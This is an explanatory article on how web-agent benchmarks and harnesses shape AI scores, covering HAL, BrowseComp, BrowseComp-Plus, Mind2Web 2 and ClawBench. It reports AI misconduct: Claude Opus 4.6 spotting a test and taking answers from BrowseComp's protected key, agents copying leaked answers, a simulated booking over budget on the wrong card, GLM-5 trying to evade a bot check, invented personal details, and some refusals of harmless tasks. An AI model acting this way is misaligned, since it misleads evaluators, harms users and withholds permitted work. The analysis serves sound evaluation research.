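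The changes also nearly cancel out, averaging a gain of 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 54% to 32% on simulated airline customer service, while o4-mini rose from 31% to 58% on programming-contest problems. On Online-Mind2Web, no model moved by more than two points. Many of the small changes are probably noise, since a four-point change on the airline benchmark amounts to two tasks. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The results are a reason to test extra reasoning before paying for it, but they don't establish that reasoning does harm.

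### Reading the trajectories

The researchers then had an LLM judge, GPT-5, search the trajectories from four benchmarks, including AssistantBench, for particular kinds of behaviour. They checked samples of the flagged runs by hand. On AssistantBench, they checked 49 flags for broken instructions and agreed with 87% of them. They didn't measure how many cases the judge missed.

Many failures had little to do with the model's ability to search. The judge attributed 56% of the AssistantBench runs that scored zero to an obstacle such as a crashed browser, and it found such obstacles in 2% of the runs that earned any credit. Crashed runs count against the model in the same way as wrong answers, even though they are not valid completions.

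Other failures came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench tells the system not to guess and to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this so strictly that it withheld correct answers it had already found. Browser-Use, however, has the model give up by marking the task as unsuccessful, and the model can add an explanation. Claude Opus 4 did this after it failed to identify the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island in a certain period. The grader treated the explanation as an answer and marked it wrong.

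In eight cases on AssistantBench, a system found the stored answer on Hugging Face's dataset site or in a summary of a research paper, a growing problem for benchmarks that allow web search. The paper's abstract describes this as searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but the three cases the paper prints are more innocent. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for files on the dog genome, landed on a page containing the question it was working on, identified it as a benchmark, and searched elsewhere. In another, the same model found the answer and then looked for independent confirmation. In the third, GPT-4.1 found an answer but declined to use it. The exposure is still a problem because a copied answer would have earned full credit.

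In the most alarming examples, Claude Opus 4.1 booked flights for $2,010 for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and charged the wrong payment method. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. These errors occurred in TAU-bench Airline, where a language model plays the customer and the airline's database is simulated, so no real customer lost anything. Under an ordinary accuracy score, a system that charges the wrong card and one that does nothing both get zero, though a customer would much prefer the second.

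These bookings happened in a harness that Kapoor and colleagues later excluded. It came with the benchmark's official code and included worked examples for the model to imitate, some of which were tasks from the test. They had spent about $1,000 on those runs before they found the leak in the trajectories. The leak invalidates the harness's accuracy scores, but it doesn't account for the wrong charges, since seeing test tasks in advance should have made mistakes less likely.

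### Generalizability theory

HAL's results give two rankings of the models on Online-Mind2Web. Hardy and colleagues study how far any such ranking would generalize to other tasks and harnesses. They use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational tests and set out in a 1972 book.

A harness that lowers every model's score equally leaves their order on the leaderboard unchanged, but one that suits some models better than others moves those models up at the expense of the rest. Testing on more tasks won't correct this, because the same harness will give the same models an advantage again. Adding more harnesses will, provided they suit different models.

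The theory divides the variation in scores into parts, each measured as a variance:

- *V*(model) is the variance of lasting differences between models, averaged over tasks and harnesses.
- *V*(model × harness) is the variance of the interaction between models and harnesses.
- *V*(model × task) comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.
- *V*(residual) is what remains, including chance.

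If every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *h* harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × harness)/*h* + *V*(residual)/(*th*)]

The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the squared correlation between the scores the models received and the scores they would average over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind. If a harness raises every model's score equally, the formula leaves that increase out because it doesn't change the models' order.

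Each run either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues work with the log-odds of passing. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of passing, 1 means about 73% and 2 means about 88%. On this scale, the standard value for the residual variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose an invented leaderboard has a model variance of 1, a model-by-task variance of 1, a model-by-harness variance of 0.5 and a residual variance of 3.29. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the error terms are 1/50 = 0.02, 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 3.29/100 = 0.033. They add up to 0.303, so reliability is 1/1.303, or about 0.77.

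| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Sum of error terms | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.276 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.161 | 0.86 |

Doubling the number of tasks barely helps, and the 0.25 that comes from having only two harnesses would remain even with unlimited tasks. Doubling the number of harnesses helps far more and takes the same number of runs as doubling the tasks.

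For someone choosing a finished system, differences between harnesses count as signal:

system reliability = *S* / [*S* + (*V*(model × task) + *V*(harness × task) + *V*(residual))/*t*]

Here *S* is the sum of the model, harness and model-by-harness variances. If the invented leaderboard also has a harness variance of 0.5 and a harness-by-task variance of 1, *S* is 2. With 50 tasks, reliability is 0.95. The same data therefore rank systems very well but models only moderately well.

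### How reliable the real rankings are

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from a later and larger copy of HAL's data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses. They count one model at two reasoning settings as two models. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. The three web and assistant benchmarks have the lowest model reliability of all:

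| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether systems can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code, is the most reliable of the nine benchmarks for ranking models. TAU-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, but only 0.097. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and would gain almost nothing.

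Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two randomly chosen harnesses at 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The raw scores support the low figure for Online-Mind2Web. Across the ten model settings that ran in both SeeAct and Browser-Use, the correlation between scores in the two harnesses is only 0.07, so a model's score in one was practically useless for predicting its score in the other.

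Those figures also suggest that the published model reliabilities describe a ranking made in a single harness. When there are many tasks, the formulas for the agreement between two harnesses and the reliability of one harness's ranking give almost the same value, and the two estimates for Online-Mind2Web are 0.151 and 0.148. Averaging each model's results over two harnesses would raise the reliability to about 0.26, which is still poor.

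Harnesses also affect which tasks a system solves, often without changing its total. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. That could explain why SeeAct and Browser-Use have similar averages. The researchers' analysis of all nine benchmarks together finds that overall ability varies about as much between harnesses as between models, but the estimate for harnesses is so uncertain that the true variation between them could be close to zero.

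Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. A company might deploy any model that scores above 40%, but an easier set of tasks or a better harness can raise every model above that threshold without changing their order. Hardy and colleagues find that scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of the scores is close to zero on several.

### Two or three harnesses are very few

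The calculation assumes that harnesses are drawn at random from a wider population, but HAL's harnesses were not. Researchers often developed them together with the benchmark, and eleven of the thirteen appear on only one benchmark. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, too few to estimate precisely how much harnesses vary. On Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement between harnesses is 0.004 to 0.577, so two new harnesses might show almost no agreement or agree moderately well.

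Some benchmarks have even less evidence than the number of harnesses suggests. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 pairings, so just one model ran in both. Its estimate of how models and harnesses interact therefore depends heavily on Hardy and colleagues' initial statistical assumptions. The web benchmarks have more evidence, since at least ten models ran in both harnesses on each.

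If a fault ruined a whole batch, as may have happened to Claude Opus 4.1 on GAIA, a single run would make the low score look like a lasting weakness of that model in that harness. The system ranking would then seem more reliable than it is, and the model ranking would seem less reliable than it is. Repeating some of the batches on another day would help distinguish temporary faults from lasting weaknesses, but HAL has few such repeats.

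As in the crossed comparisons, the result also depends on how widely the tested models vary in ability. Adding a few much weaker models to Online-Mind2Web would raise its reliability even if the tasks stayed the same. The estimates therefore apply to the models HAL tested, most of them from 2025, and newer models might be easier or harder to tell apart. High reliability also doesn't mean that a benchmark can distinguish systems with similar scores. The reliability for systems on Online-Mind2Web is 0.974, but with 300 tasks, the two-point difference between GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use could easily be due to chance.

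Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of tasks over many benchmarks when ranking models for agent work in general. They project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144 instead of more than $47,000. Their adjusted ranking also agreed with each of four held-out benchmarks better than a ranking by average score did, but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the improvement could be due to chance.

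Pooling doesn't help someone who wants to know which model is best at web tasks, because most of the pooled evidence would come from programming and science. They would need more harnesses. If the estimates for Online-Mind2Web are right, reaching a reliability of 0.75 there would take about 17 harnesses, even with unlimited tasks. That number is very rough because the interval is wide, but two harnesses are almost certainly too few.

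## Finding hard facts on the open web with BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether an agent system can find one obscure fact by searching the web. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 1,266 short-answer questions. The system gives a final answer and states its confidence as a percentage, and an LLM judge compares the answer with the stored one. According to *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, a BrowseComp question takes more than 50 actions on average, compared with 10 to 50 for GAIA and AssistantBench and fewer than 10 for Online-Mind2Web.

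### Writing a question backwards

The question writers started from a fact and worked back to a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. In an invented example, a writer finds a scanned museum newsletter about Edith Marlow, a schoolteacher who sailed to Iceland in 1934 on the trawler *Kittiwake* to collect mosses. The writer chooses the trawler's name as the answer, then looks for facts about Marlow on unrelated pages. The writer learns from a local history site that the girls' school where Marlow taught burned down in 1961, and from a sports database that her brother was an Olympic rower in 1928.

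Then the writer removes the names and makes the dates vague: "Between the wars, a teacher collected mosses on an island in the North Atlantic. Her school later burned down, and her brother rowed at the Olympics. On which vessel did she travel?" Finally, the writer tries a few obvious searches. If the newsletter turns up, the clues are too specific and the writer rewrites them.

Anyone who has the answer can check it in minutes by opening three pages, but the question contains no name to search for. Many schools have burned down, thousands of people have rowed at the Olympics, and the newsletter mentions neither the fire nor the brother. A system has to list candidates that fit one clue, test them against another and discard nearly all of them.

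The writer knows that Marlow fits the clues but can't be sure that nobody else does. If a second moss-collecting teacher fits, a system that finds her gets no credit for a reasonable answer.

### From 51.5% to 91.5%

OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report, scored 51.5% on BrowseComp in 2025. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian et al., 2026) reports scores of 2.8% for WebThinker and 10.5% for WebSailor, two open research systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 91.5%.

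The table below combines scores from OpenAI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, R&D World (2026) and Steel.dev's leaderboard. The models' makers reported these scores, using their own tools and settings. The last column gives the context length that triggers compaction (summarising old messages) and the total token limit, where known.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Context policy with one agent |
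|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 83.7% | 86.6% | Compaction at 50,000 tokens, 10 million in total |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 84.3% | 88.5% | Compaction |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 88.0% | 93.3% | Compaction, 10 million tokens in total |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 90.4% | 92.2% (four agents) | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 91.2% | – | Compaction at 300,000 tokens |
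| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.8% | – | Compaction at 200,000 tokens, 10 million in total |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 91.5% | – | Not stated |

The table has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which came out later. The top single-agent scores in the table are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points, or 14 questions, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also reports the highest score across reasoning efforts, so its figures are presumably the best of several runs of the benchmark.

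### What else goes into a score

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, 74.9% with context management, and 78.4% in Moonshot's "Agent Swarm", which runs several agents at once. The harness thus added almost 18 points to the same model's score. Changing only the context policy can also make a large difference. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 69.0% with simple "context folding" and 78.6% with a "discard-all" strategy, whose name suggests that it clears the history instead of condensing it.

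Newer models may benefit less from context management. Kimi K3 scored 90.4% with a million-token context and no management, 0.8 points below its score with compaction. But a model that already answers nine in ten questions correctly has little room to improve, so the smaller difference doesn't prove that context management no longer matters.

Scores also depend on the token budget. Anthropic found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per question clearly improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on the hardest questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit. Opus 4.6 also did better with extended reasoning switched off, which is how Anthropic reported its scores. A small model can score well with a large budget. For example, AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained for research tasks, scored 84.0%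 with up to 1,500 turns per question.

In Anthropic's multi-agent set-up for Opus 4.6, an orchestrator with no search tools splits up the work and starts subagents, each with a 200,000-token context. This set-up scored 2.8 points higher than a single agent. Anthropic gives a token limit for the orchestrator but no total for the subagents, so the gain may come partly from extra computation.

Hu and colleagues tested how much parallel agents help on 200 BrowseComp questions, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single agent scored 56.2%, as did a swarm design, while two agents under a central planner scored 59.0%. The researchers' own design scored 71.2%. In this design, whenever an agent's context fills up, a separate small model writes a note about what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. The other agent can read the note and ask for details. In the moss example, one agent might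 rule out every rower from 1924, so the other wouldn't need to check them again.

Sharing notes seems to help much more than just adding an agent. But the notes also replace the agent's own old messages, so some of the 15 points could come from better context compression. Accuracy was highest when an agent accumulated 32,000 tokens of context before writing a note, and lower at both 16,000 and 128,000.

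The search engine is also part of the system. OpenRouter, which sells access to many suppliers' models, tested four models with four search providers in August 2026. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 search turns, scored 89.0%. Such a test can compare search services on a given day, but nobody outside the search providers can inspect their indexes or stop them from changing.

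### Replacing the web with 100,195 documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so that researchers could change the search method without changing anything else. BrowseComp included questions and answers but not the pages that support them, so the team had to find those pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for a supporting page for every clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because at least one page wouldn't download.

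Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and made sure the passages together were enough to answer the question. When o3's pages were not enough, they spent at least 20 minutes searching for others before giving up. Of these questions, 830 passed.

A collection of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and added the results as distractors. For the moss question, the distractors might include pages about other botanists in Iceland and other schools that burned down. On average, each question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors.

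The *retriever* is the program that ranks documents for a query. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the closest matches. It can find "the academy was lost in a blaze" when the query says "school burned down". Chen and colleagues ran each model with both retrievers. Each search returned five documents, and the model received only the first 512 tokens of each.

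| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 9.8 |
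| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Every model did better with Qwen3-Embedding-8B than with BM25, but some gained more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when using BM25, but fell behind all four with the better retriever. The gaps are several points on 830 questions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also searched the least of these five models, which may have limited its gain, though the experiment doesn't test that.

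Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the supporting documents at once. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Both can usually work out the answer once they have the evidence, so their low scores when they have to search come mostly from failing to find it. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, even though the prompt told it to use the search tool.

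To search well, an agent needs to break the question into smaller queries. When the researchers entered the whole question as a single query, the top five results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B included only 14.5% of the supporting documents, and those from BM25 included 1.2%. More reasoning helped here, whereas results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard were mixed. The accuracy of the smaller model gpt-oss-20B rose from 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting to 34.6% at its highest, while its searches increased from about 2 per question to 24.

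The fixed collection also made it possible to measure the effect of a page reader. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents instead of seeing only their first 512 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained 1.3 points because it opened a document for only about one question in four.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

A fixed collection doesn't test whether a system can operate a website's filters, open a collapsed section or notice that a page has changed. The team also dropped 436 of the original 1,266 questions, largely because the evidence was hard to find or download, and those questions may well have been harder than average. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore not comparable with scores on BrowseComp.

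The collection is also tiny compared with the web, and nearly every document in it was included because of one of the questions. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added millions of general web pages, bringing the total to 9.77 million documents. They describe this as a tenfold increase, but their own counts make it nearly a hundredfold. They conclude that the ranking of retrievers and agents stayed the same.

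That is true of their results, but the gap between the retrievers shrank. With Qwen3-32B, the advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The researchers ran this test only with Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, another weak agent, so it is still unknown how a strong system would perform with the larger collection.

*CORE* (2026) describes two later versions with more independent collections. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 questions and about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles from November 2023. The second version uses ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens that other researchers assembled without BrowseComp in mind. It includes only questions for which the collection contains evidence for every step, as checked by an automatic test, a separate agent and human reviewers.

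Separating the retriever from the agent also becomes harder as agents improve. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents searched the BrowseComp-Plus documents with command-line tools instead of a retriever, so there was no separate retrieval component to swap.

Someone choosing a research product should test it on the live web, since the company's search engine is part of what they are buying. Comparing retrievers or training methods requires the fixed collection. For example, *CAFE* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%. On the live web, a change that small could come from the search engine rather than the training.

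### When the answers are online

If someone quotes the moss question and its answer in a blog post, an agent that searches for the question's wording may find the post and get the answer in one step instead of through a long search. Log inspection on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found such cases on AssistantBench. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the same problem with BrowseComp, whose answers have leaked through research papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions.

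After long, unsuccessful searches, Opus 4.6 also suspected that a question came from a test, worked out which one and obtained the answer from the benchmark's protected answer key. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour before. According to The Decoder, it happened on two of the 1,266 questions, in the multi-agent set-up. Anthropic regards it as a warning of how far a model may go to complete a task, not as an alignment failure (a conflict between the model's behaviour and what people intended). The system's score shouldn't count these answers as successes, because it took them from the key instead of finding the facts on the web.

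An improved detection method later flagged three more questions that Opus 4.6 had answered by unintended means in the best single-agent run, and 11 in the multi-agent run. Most of these cases presumably involved leaked answers, since the model recognised the test on only two questions. Several agents searching at once have more chances to find a leaked page, so we would expect more cases in the multi-agent run, but the difference between 3 and 11 is too small to confirm this effect.

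Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. It marked the three single-agent answers wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent run, it reran the 11 questions with the leaks blocked. The system answered eight correctly, so this score also lost three questions, falling from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.9%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

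So the known cases made little difference to the scores. Undetected cases are more worrying, since Anthropic's first check missed some. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the company blocks known leak sites in both the search tool and the page reader. Another Claude model then checks every trajectory for signs of copying, and people review what it flags. Blocking works only for pages that someone has already found, and new ones keep appearing.

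A fixed document collection prevents answers from leaking through live search, provided the agent has no other access to the internet. It doesn't help if the model saw the answers during training. Running the model without a search tool would give a rough estimate of how many questions it can answer from training alone.

### Grading a long answer with a rubric

BrowseComp's short answers make grading easy, but people rarely need a single obscure fact. They ask for a list of products within a budget, or for hotels with rooms available next weekend, and they want links to check the answers. *Mind2Web 2*, from researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, criticises BrowseComp for departing from what users ask in practice. The team spent at least 1,000 hours building 130 tasks whose answers can be long, can change from day to day and must cite their sources.

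Each task has a tree-shaped rubric because there is no stored answer to compare against. Suppose a user wants three hotels in Lisbon that cost under €150 a night and offer free cancellation. The tree has a branch for each hotel, and each branch ends in yes-or-no checks on whether the price is low enough, whether cancellation is free, and whether the cited page supports both statements. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the scores then move up the tree.

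Some parts of a rubric are *critical*, which means that failing one of them fails the whole branch above it. For any point *v* in the tree, the score *s*(*v*) is:

- 0 if any critical part directly below *v* scores less than 1
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical parts directly below *v*
- 1 if all the parts below *v* are critical and all of them pass

In the Lisbon task, every check for a hotel is critical, but the individual hotels are not. If two hotels pass every check and the third fails because it costs €170, the branches score 1, 1 and 0, and the answer scores 0.67. If the rubric also had a critical check that the three hotels are different, an answer that listed the same hotel three times would score 0. The benchmark reports the average score as "partial completion" and the share of perfect answers as the "success rate". The answer that scored 0.67 would count as 0.67 towards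 partial completion and 0 towards the success rate.

Real rubrics are much bigger, with 34 checks on average and 357 at most. Each task has its own *judge agent*, a program that carries out these checks. It uses a language model to pull names, prices and links out of the answer, opens the cited pages, and asks the model whether the text and a screenshot support each statement. A language model wrote the first draft of each program, and people corrected it in two rounds.

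To compare the judge agents with human judgement, the team had a human evaluator repeat 720 checks from 15 tasks. The evaluator and the agents disagreed on 35. An experienced developer of the judge agents reviewed these with the evaluator and concluded that the evaluator had been wrong in 27. In another, two sources gave different years. That left seven errors by the judge agents. Three were misjudgements, and in the other four the evidence was in a collapsed section of a page. The team therefore reports that 99% of the judge agents' checks were correct.

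The unadjusted agreement was 95%. The 99% figure relies on a developer who was not independent, and the review didn't cover checks on which the person and the judge agent made the same mistake. Even with a 1% error rate, an answer with 34 checks would have about a 28% chance of at least one wrong verdict if errors were independent. One wrong verdict on a critical check can turn a perfect answer into a failure, so the success rate is less reliable than the 99% suggests. Partial completion should be affected less, because an error in one branch usually doesn't affect the others.

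Leaks are less of a threat to Mind2Web 2 than to BrowseComp because the Mind2Web 2 team keeps the grading programs for 120 of the 130 tasks private, and leaked answers such as hotel prices soon go out of date.

In the first tests in 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, with a partial completion of 0.54 and a success rate of 28%. People who tried 30 of the tasks reached a partial completion of 0.79 and a success rate of 54%, but took about 18 minutes per task, compared with 8 for OpenAI's system. Longer answers didn't score higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote about 3,400 words per answer and reached a partial completion of 0.45, while OpenAI's system wrote about 560 words.

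Most systems did worse on the 57 Mind2Web 2 tasks whose answers change over time. OpenAI's Operator, which controls a browser directly, did about as well on these tasks as on the others, though its overall score was low. In a task about fellowships, Operator opened the right page but gave a link that differed from the real one by a few words. BrowseComp grades only a short answer, so it would have accepted this one, but a user couldn't have checked it with that link. Mind2Web 2 grades only what a system writes, so it doesn't cover tasks that change something on a website, such as placing an order.

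## Completing everyday tasks on live websites with ClawBench

Orders, bookings and applications are hard to test because they affect other people. If eight agent systems each apply for the same flat, a real landlord receives eight fake applications. Most earlier benchmarks avoided this by using copies of websites or, like Online-Mind2Web, by asking mainly for information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) lets agents work on the real websites but blocks the one request that would place the order or submit the application. A different team ran the crossed comparison of four models.

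### Blocking the final request

ClawBench's 153 tasks cover 144 websites and include ordering a meal on DoorDash, creating a poll on Doodle and getting car-insurance quotes. Participants listed websites they regularly used and proposed tasks for them. The team then removed tasks that it couldn't stop safely, including real payments and subscriptions with no suitable request to block.

The persona is Alex Green, an invented resident of Toronto with a home address, a date of birth, a résumé and a fake credit card. Each run starts with an empty browser profile and a new email address, so the agent usually has to register an account first. ClawBench therefore doesn't test how agents work in accounts that already hold a person's history.

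When someone presses "Place order", the browser sends the website's server a request that creates the order. For each task, a person first completed it in the same recorded browser and identified this final request by its address, its type and the fields it must contain. During an agent's run, software compares outgoing requests with that description. When one matches, the software saves its contents, blocks it and ends the run. All earlier requests reach the website as usual, so the agent has to deal with real menus, sign-up forms and bot checks.

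The team also examined 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. Only 464 contained words such as "checkout" or "payment", and none of those completed a purchase or anything similar. But the method doesn't prevent every real effect, because the websites still receive abandoned shopping carts and accounts in Alex Green's name.

Many paid tasks don't use the interceptor. The software documentation for NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026) explains that tasks behind a payment wall have a placeholder that no request can match. The fake card prevents the purchase instead. The interceptor stopped a request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs in the main experiment, but about 215 runs passed, so at least 104 passes depend entirely on how the judge interpreted the recording.

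### From instruction to verdict

ClawBench records video, screenshots, network traffic, browser actions and the agent's messages for each run. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's recording with one of a person doing the same task, then returns a pass or a fail with reasons. The human recording shows where the task ends and which values belong in which fields. The agent can take a different route from the person as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

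One task asks for a cleanser and a serum from a particular collection on Soko Glam, a skincare shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the collection, added a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum to the cart, and opened the checkout page. It entered the email address and name, but the run ended while it was typing the street address. The judge failed the run because the agent never made the final submission, as the person had.

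The interceptor had caught a preliminary request that the shop's checkout software sent with the address, city and phone number still empty. Since the interceptor ends a run when it catches a match, it probably treated this request as the order and stopped the agent in the middle of typing a word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the run as a failure of commitment, in which the model does everything correctly but doesn't press the last button. However, the judge's rubric passes unfinished runs that the interceptor stopped if all earlier inputs were correct, so this run arguably deserved a pass.

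This matters because hesitation before the final step is one of the paper's main findings. The team classified the Soko Glam run as one of seven Sonnet failures that stopped just before submission. It is unclear whether the interceptor also ended any of the other six.

Under the rubric, an agent that stops because a website requires phone verification can also pass if its earlier steps were correct. But an agent that doesn't get past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) fails, even though the researchers say the benchmark isn't intended for bypassing anti-bot systems.

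### Eight models in OpenClaw

The main experiment ran eight models in OpenClaw, a harness that gave each model the same browser and actions. Each model attempted each task once, with a 30-minute limit.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 minutes |
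| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 8 minutes |

The human reference runs took a median of 4.4 minutes. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model, and no task was solved by all eight. Qwen 3.5 solved only three more tasks than GLM-5, so their order could easily be due to chance.

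Including failed attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $22.50 per passed task and GLM-5 about $2.65. GLM-5 reached the time limit in 69 of its 153 runs, so it might have scored higher with more time or a faster server.

Sonnet passed 50% of the finance and academic tasks and 44% of the daily-life tasks, but only 19% of the work tasks and 11% of the software-development tasks. GLM-5 was the best model on work tasks, at 38%, but passed no travel tasks. These categories are small. Sonnet's 50% in finance, for example, is three passes out of six tasks. Job searching was especially difficult. Only one of the 48 attempts by six models passed. Bot defences on job sites such as Indeed and ZipRecruiter probably explain some of these failures.

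The team read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and assigned each one or more causes. Bot defences were the most common, with eight cases, followed by the seven in which the agent apparently stopped before submitting. The agent got stuck at login or registration in five cases and chose the wrong version of a product in four. It got caught in a loop in three and invented personal details in two.

GLM-5 ran into a bot check when asked to apply for a flat on Zillow. It recognised the "press and hold" test, tried several ways around it, then switched to another rental site and never submitted an application. A better model might have reported the obstacle to the user, but that would still have counted as a failure.

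Some of these obstacles come from the harness. The agents' keystrokes were 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, compared with about 200 for people, and their mouse pointers didn't move continuously across the page. In OpenClaw, the model only specifies what text goes into a field, and the harness produces the keystrokes. If a website blocks the agent because of its typing speed, a model that plans better won't help.

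GPT-5.4's result is also a poor measure of its ability to use websites. In at least half of its runs, the browser sent no requests, so the agent can't have loaded the website. GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, which may partly explain this, but they don't report how many refusals came from GPT-5.4.

### The same tasks in another harness

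Later results on the same 153 tasks are much higher. By mid-2026, NAIL Group had published scores for six models in Hermes, another open-source harness. Three of the models had also run in OpenClaw:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the Hermes harness, at 61.4%. The documentation still lists 33.3% as the top score in several places, so it helps to check the harness and date of any ClawBench figure before quoting it.

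Sonnet gained almost 24 points, more than the 15-point gap between it and Haiku in OpenClaw. The websites may have changed between the two sets of runs, so the harness might not explain the whole gain. It probably explains most of it, because the gain is large and all three models improved. Much of the shortfall behind Sonnet's 33.3% therefore seems to come from OpenClaw, although the paper's abstract presents the score as evidence of gaps in current AI agents.

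Using one harness still makes the comparison of models fairer, but Sonnet and GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort while the others used their providers' default settings. The three models that ran in both harnesses ranked in the same order in each, which is mildly reassuring, but three models are too few to show that the full ranking would hold in another harness. Hardy and colleagues' analysis of Online-Mind2Web gives reason to doubt that it would.

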